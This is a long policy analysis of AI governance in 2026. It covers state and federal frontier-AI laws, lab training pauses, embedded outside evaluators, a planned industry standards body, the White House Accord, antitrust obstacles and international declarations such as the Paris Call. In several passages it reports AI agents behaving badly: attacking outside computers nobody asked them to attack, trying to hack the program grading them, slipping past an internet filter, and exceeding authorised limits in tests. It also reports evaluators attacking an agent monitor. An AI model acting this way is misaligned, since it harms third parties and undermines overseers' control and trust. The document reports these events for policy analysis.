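Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues for a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. At a debate on 1 December, he cited online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He also warned that costs would fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

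These complaints are reasonable for state technology laws in general but apply poorly to the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The better argument against leaving the matter to the states is that future laws may diverge and a catastrophe would affect more than one state. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

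Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not acted. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments federal lawmakers can build on. He objected to the proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

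The federal bills reuse many state definitions and duties, which supports the claim that states supplied a working model. The state laws have been less useful as experiments. The three laws are similar, so they give little evidence about which approach works best, and the biggest difference among them, the Illinois audit, will have no results before 2028.

State laws have also created pressure for a federal law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promoted it partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and companies that want a single standard now need Congress to pass one. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

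### From a ceiling to a floor

Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as a ceiling, Illinois would have to give up its stricter 72-hour rule. Illinois could keep that rule if the federal deadline were a floor, which would override only slower state deadlines.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause into a floor that states could exceed. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead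 without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal minimum standard would preserve stricter state rules, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when a state law requires faster reports and the federal law requires better audits.

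The three states have already offered a limited compromise by making conditional commitments to defer to federal standards. Their laws let developers comply, at least for incident reporting, by meeting a federal standard that the state recognises as substantially equivalent. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047 and use the same $100 million figure for training costs. He wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December.

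In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will still need Republican help, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It may be even less willing to sign a bill that leaves the states free to add their own requirements.

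## Outside evaluators and training pauses in 2026, and the plan for a joint standards body

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that no company could slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety among the signatories. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and said the field needed tools to control its own pace so that society could prepare.

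Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own, mostly for a few weeks and after accidents. They also began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, signed a voluntary accord with the White House and, with Google, started planning an industry standards body.

### Pausing alone

OpenAI first paused training after the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. In August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

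The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India gives this incident as the cause, while the Associated Press points to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

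Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning tasks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Unlike these pauses, its November delay of at least six weeks was not prompted by an accident.

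Rivals showed little sign of slowing down in response. xAI (now called SpaceXAI) released Grok 4.6 in August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting the hold. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident with the chatbot, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group of users.

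Companies prepare such releases for months, so the dates don't show that anyone rushed to take advantage of a pause. Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In his view, companies that look after their own products do not need to coordinate.

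It is also hard to tell how much the companies slowed down overall. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff, and it thought the pace could rise further. Amodei published his call for a slowdown partway through METR's review, so the figure is weak evidence about what Anthropic did afterwards. But development had already sped up so much by the time Anthropic began its delays that a six-week wait would still leave it moving much faster than the year before.

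Both companies slowed down without an agreement, so the letter's claim was wrong if taken literally. The pauses were too short to test the more serious version of the claim, that no company will give up its position in the race while others continue. Most of the pauses let a company repair controls that had just failed, which it had good reason to do whatever its rivals did. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice by delaying its stock market listing while it worked on safety, but a company dealing with a series of accidents might have wanted to wait anyway.

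### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had even tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

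He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument depends on companies using the time for safety research.

His plan has three steps:

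1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

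Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. He called this step key to checking any later promise to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh's model helps explain why. A secret lead is tempting because rivals discover it only when the company deploys the new AI model. An evaluator working inside the company could notice a broken promise months earlier, and a company that expects this has less to gain from breaking it. This works only if the evaluator is free to tell outsiders.

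The third step is the furthest from happening. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a general slowdown hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, called the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world. Washington and Beijing did agree later that month to begin a dialogue on AI.

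Within days, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, promised to take the first step too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

### What access the evaluators got

Anthropic announced a month later that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them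 publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Only METR has this much access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

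OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
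| METR | Make separate assessments of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training |

Most of these projects are limited. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. The assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems when a particular evaluation calls for them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

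If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance comes to Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have something worrying to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo may also tell the public how OpenAI limited its work, so readers of its report should at least be able to judge what Apollo could have missed.

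Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the promise. Anthropic came closer to what Amodei had described, but Mowshowitz says neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have valuable trade secrets to protect.

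Reuters reported in October that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to embarrass a company that might not invite them back. Recent work by METR is some evidence against this worry. One of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published its finding that Anthropic's development had sped up, while Anthropic's chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

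Both reviews were separate from the new programmes. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had arranged METR's review of its pace well before committing to embedded evaluators. He also defended heavy redactions, saying that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the redactions also hide information that rivals would need to check a promise to slow down. An evaluator might solve this by publishing only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit.

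### The plan for a standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a form of Amodei's second step, coordination among companies. He called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

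The three companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House had also told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

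That condition gave any large company that disagreed a lot of power. Zuckerberg rejected coordinated standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The three companies therefore decided to go ahead with a coalition standard without Meta or the government.

The planners tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing of models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also work out what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, which could make them easier to compare. The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has too few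 resources to do it thoroughly. It isn't clear what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

The companies' own statements suggest that SAFA was still in preparation, although some reports treat it as already launched. In September, OpenAI confirmed only that it was working on such a body. In mid-November, OpenAI responded to criticism of its embedded assessors by saying that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations. If SAFA had been operating by then, setting such standards would have been among its first tasks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the founders aimed to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

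### The White House Accord

While the plan for SAFA moved slowly, the White House arranged a looser agreement that more companies could accept. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" earlier that month, called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no law enforces it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

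The signatories promised controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord had no deadlines until company representatives agreed on them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table uses the White House's account of that meeting, as Reuters reported it in The Standard, and compares the promises with what signatories had already done.

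| Promise | Deadline | Already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring team | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic had risk assessment teams, and OpenAI was monitoring its own agents |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year and had employee-like access from October, and OpenAI had signed up four assessors in November |
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | All six companies had published safety frameworks |
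| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | OpenAI had set up a board committee on safety in 2024 |

The accord therefore requires little new from OpenAI or Anthropic. It could change more at a company that had not planned to let outsiders examine its work. Meta's signature is notable because Zuckerberg had rejected coordination only weeks earlier. Nvidia signed too, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called talk of AI destroying humanity irresponsible. Both could sign because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and, apparently, write its own minimum standards. It also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

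The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a reasonable priority after the summer's break-ins, but a company could satisfy it with anything from constant monitoring to a short policy document. An external auditor with a narrow contract and no right to publish would apparently also count. That is far less than the employee-like access Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks before the signing, so OpenAI could truthfully say in November that it was honouring the accord even though it fell short of Altman's promise.

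State law may give the accord some legal force. If a company writes the new controls into the safety framework that California, New York or Illinois requires it to publish, it can be fined for breaking them. A company can avoid this by keeping the controls in a separate document.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890. Its first section prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone does not break that section, however much it restricts its output, because there is no agreement.

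If Anthropic alone delays a model by six weeks, its customers can buy from OpenAI in the meantime. They lose that choice if the two companies agree that both will wait. The joint delay may well bring a larger safety benefit, but it also restricts competition more. Courts normally treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety in that market, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down would similarly be arguing that competition itself is the danger.

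An agreement on how to test a model or report an incident is much safer legally than one that limits the pace of development. Industries routinely write technical standards, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. The legal risk rises when a standard keeps out competitors or bars everyone from releasing a product before a set date. SAFA's planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors mostly falls into the safer category.

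Conditional commitments can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with inviting its only major rival to collude. Valassis had explained on a public call with investors how it would set its prices depending on what the rival did. An AI company that announced "we will delay our next model if our competitors delay theirs" would have a better motive but would be making a similar offer. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators avoids this problem because it did not depend on what others did. Altman's promise to match it is also fairly safe, since letting evaluators in does not reduce what OpenAI sells.

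#### Possible remedies

Amodei proposes that the government give frontier developers a waiver so that they could coordinate without fear of being sued. A waiver that protected them from private lawsuits as well as prosecution would need an act of Congress. The companies can already ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan. A favourable answer makes prosecution unlikely but does not stop customers or competitors from suing.

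Under a 2004 law, standards bodies that notify the authorities of their work can avoid the triple damages that successful antitrust plaintiffs usually receive. To qualify, a body must be open and balance different interests, which might be difficult for SAFA if its three founders controlled it. The law protects only the body itself, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be exposed as members.

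This makes the loss of federal oversight more serious, because SAFA would copy FINRA's structure without the supervision that helps make it lawful. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, and this supervision is an important reason why courts tolerate stockbrokers regulating one another.

Government could also set the limit itself. If a statute required every developer to slow down, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier in general. This is the cleanest legal solution, but it depends on Congress, which has not yet passed any law on the safety of frontier AI.

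### Who would write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules, but objects to a few companies in one country writing them, protected by an antitrust waiver, and deciding how fast everyone else can go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race for market share is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

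A slowdown could protect the leading companies. Suppose a smaller company is six months behind the leader at today's pace. If every company halves its pace, the smaller one needs a year to reach the leader's present position, which gives the leader six more months to sign up customers. But if the rule limits only models more capable than any now on sale, the smaller company can continue at full speed until it catches up, and the rule mainly slows the leader.

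Rules on auditing could favour the leaders in a less visible way. A requirement to house six evaluators and answer their questions is a minor expense for Google but a major one for a company with a hundred employees. Incumbents have also used a standards body to block a competitor. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's building code. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

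Amodei replies that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants a federal law that would let states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly, so he argues that companies should begin setting standards now, with embedded evaluators to check on them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

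This is a good answer for standards on testing and incident reports. Waiting for Congress would leave the public with less information, and a later law could replace whatever the companies had written. It is less convincing for limits on pace, because a few years of protection could decide which companies survive, and a later law could not easily undo that. Gomez has an interest here too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and would have to follow their standards or explain why it did not.

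SAFA's founders could meet some of these objections by giving votes to smaller developers, customers and independent researchers. That would also help SAFA qualify for protection under the 2004 law. But the more groups that have a say, the longer SAFA will take to reach agreement, and the companies' main argument for starting without the government was that there was no time to wait.

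## International declarations on AI safety, from Bletchley to the Paris Call of 2026

Since 2023 governments have ended four AI summits with declarations that nobody can enforce. In general, the more countries signed a declaration, the less it required of them. In November 2026 France tried a smaller group and won the support of six governments and ten companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call is more specific than the summit declarations, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

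### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that AI poses "significant risks" and undertook to identify and study the risks they shared. But they had little basis for agreeing on rules, because they disagreed about the danger. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether those risks would materialise.

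At Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further in a declaration published by the UK government, which supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, and linking them in a network. China did not sign. Ministers from a larger group planned to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit. Sixteen companies made commitments in a separate document.

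The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. France and India, its co-chairs, had widened the agenda well beyond safety. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, as released by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025), lists safety among the qualities AI should have, along with openness and inclusiveness. The more concrete results included an observatory to track AI's energy use and a platform for AI projects in the public interest. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained that a leaked draft of the statement did not mention the dangers of superintelligent AI, according to Transformer's *Leaked* (2025).

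The first 61 signatories included China and India, but the United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports. A British spokesperson said the text did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. Stronger wording on security might have satisfied Britain, but it probably would not have persuaded the United States to sign.

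The United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It mainly promoted voluntary projects, such as sharing tools and examples of useful AI, and set no limits on developers.

| Declaration | Governments behind it | Notable absences | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Identify shared risks and study them together |
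| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Support safety institutes and link them in a network |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories at first | United States, Britain | Broad priorities, including access, openness and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary projects |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries, with 10 companies | United States, China | A common framework for testing, incident warnings and ways to shut models down |

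A small group can still produce a vague text. The G7 has seven members, but in May 2026 its digital ministers acknowledged only "certain risks" from AI and promised an "innovation-friendly approach" to them, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The United States had to agree to that text. Leaving out the least willing government seems to matter more than keeping the group small, as Underdal's law would predict.

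In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) without the support of the most reluctant governments. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed it. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and on UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached certain capabilities. But they did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests, and *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that they did not specify the capabilities. That same week President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

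### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting followed up on talks between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

The French presidency and Canada's government both listed six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Canada's government also listed ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

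The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six on the French and Canadian list, and omits Sakana AI. These nine are France and the eight other countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, so the Dutch government may have counted everyone who attended as a signatory. The French and Canadian list is probably more reliable, though the Call remains open to others.

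It is also unclear whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December or only expressed support for them. A company that signs a text is easier to hold to its wording than one that welcomes it in a press release.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign the Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists China, Google and Meta as absent. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make voluntary promises, at least when their own government asked. The EU was not officially represented at the meeting, although it makes the AI rules that already bind Finland, France and the Netherlands.

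### What the signatories promised

France presented the Paris Call as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from AI companies. Companies had already made commitments in Seoul, but in Paris they signed the same text as governments. Most of the Call's promises leave the signatories considerable freedom.

| Subject | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards | Who will write the standards, and by when |
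| Independent testing | Developers will support testing by qualified outsiders | When testing is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Publication | Signatories will publish test findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Which findings are too sensitive to publish |
| Early warning | Signatories will share information about serious incidents | Whether they need a new mechanism for doing so |
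| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop models they control, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |

The shutdown promise is among the most specific. It covers models that a company has not released, which would include the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But it only requires a developer to have a shutdown mechanism, which could be a way to restrict or pause a model. If an agent starts probing outside computers, the company still has to notice and then decide for itself whether that is serious enough to stop the agent.

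The developers' promise also covers only operations "within their control". A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish models that anyone can download, and Hugging Face distributes them. Developers acknowledged in the Call that users can remove such models' safeguards, but they did not promise to prevent it.

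The promise to support independent testing requires even less change from leading developers, because that support need only be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI's short-term agreements with four assessors would probably qualify. A smaller company that has never let outsiders test its models might have to change more.

The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The effect of this commitment depends on which such standards exist. Mistral already has to follow the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, which has no federal safety standard for frontier AI, but European rules apply to the models they offer in Europe with or without the Call.

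Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, there are still no common risk thresholds. Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement set neither a timetable nor penalties.

### Is a coalition without the United States and China useful?

A coalition standard lets willing governments start work while others refuse. Trump's remarks at the UN suggest that a binding global agreement is unlikely soon, but six governments can still test a way of classifying incidents. If Canada's experts called an incident serious and France's called it minor, the six governments could fix the definitions before inviting other countries to use them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues more generally for several centres of AI governance working in parallel.

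Some of this work also takes less effort or becomes more useful as others join. One developer's test results are hard to interpret if every company uses a different test, and governments would not each have to invent their own methods if they had a shared repository. The signatories plan to use an existing network of public testing bodies, which grew out of the Seoul summit and had the United States as a founding member. American experts could therefore adopt the same methods even if their government never signed the Call.

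Governments could also use their buying power. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, could agree on common standards for the AI they buy. In the earlier Brussels effect example, the EU accounted for a fifth of a company's sales, and selling one version worldwide was cheaper only if maintaining a separate one would cost more than €8 million. If a coalition extended the rule to half the company's sales, that threshold would fall to €5 million. But the Paris signatories did not promise to buy only from companies that meet the standards.

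A threat to stop buying would work only if governments had alternatives. A UN scientific panel said in November that countries could adapt openly available models or build narrower systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). But according to Stanford FSI's analysis, many countries may still want the most advanced models for some purposes, which gives Washington something to offer them individually.

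The main objection to the coalition is that it cannot control the activity it worries about most. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to supervise them under the Call. Google and Meta have not accepted it voluntarily either. If OpenAI honoured the shutdown promise and paused a dangerous training run, Google and Meta could continue similar runs without breaking any promise in the Call.

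Even the signatories face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the Call's contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. His criticism applies more to testing and shutdowns than to a shared repository, since companies can benefit from publishing comparable results even if no one forces them to.

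Governments may also hesitate to supervise companies they want to promote. Canada and Cohere both signed the Call shortly after Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel, but his company joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Call, which France organized. Smaller companies may be more willing to join a standard if their largest competitors are not in charge of writing it.

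The Montreal Protocol took effect only once enough countries had joined. The Call has no such condition and hardly needs one, because signatories could keep most of its promises with little sacrifice even if nobody else joined. Companies that accepted a common limit on training, however, could lose business to Google or Meta, and might reasonably insist that those companies join first.

The United States is also forming its own coalitions. A week after the Paris meeting, it and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and its supply chains. The United Arab Emirates signed it after endorsing the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Its government evidently saw no need to choose between the two groups, but belonging to both may become harder if a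 safety coalition starts refusing to buy American models.

### Talks that include Washington and Beijing

On 20 September senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

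China and the United States used different names for the talks, which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. But even a narrow agreement between them could reach companies that the Paris Call does not. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, a quick warning through an incident channel could help Beijing recognise an accident before it retaliated. The channel would not slow the development of such agents.

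Britain wants to involve a larger group. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in November that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute, Libnanews reports. His government hopes to advance international standards while promoting AI's benefits, for example in treating cancer and dementia. It has not said what an agreement would require of developers.

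The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so a G20 standard could cover nearly all the leading AI developers. However, the group normally works by consensus, and Washington has objected even to exploring international control. Britain could try to proceed without American support, as leaders did at the 2025 Johannesburg summit when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott. An AI agreement reached that way might win China's support, but it would still leave out American developers.

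## When a measure taken by one actor spreads, and when it does not

Other actors followed nearly all the first movers in the eight cases. In several cases, though, the followers copied only the less demanding part of the measure or agreed to something weaker.

| Case | First mover | Cost of moving first | Who followed | What became of the joint standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
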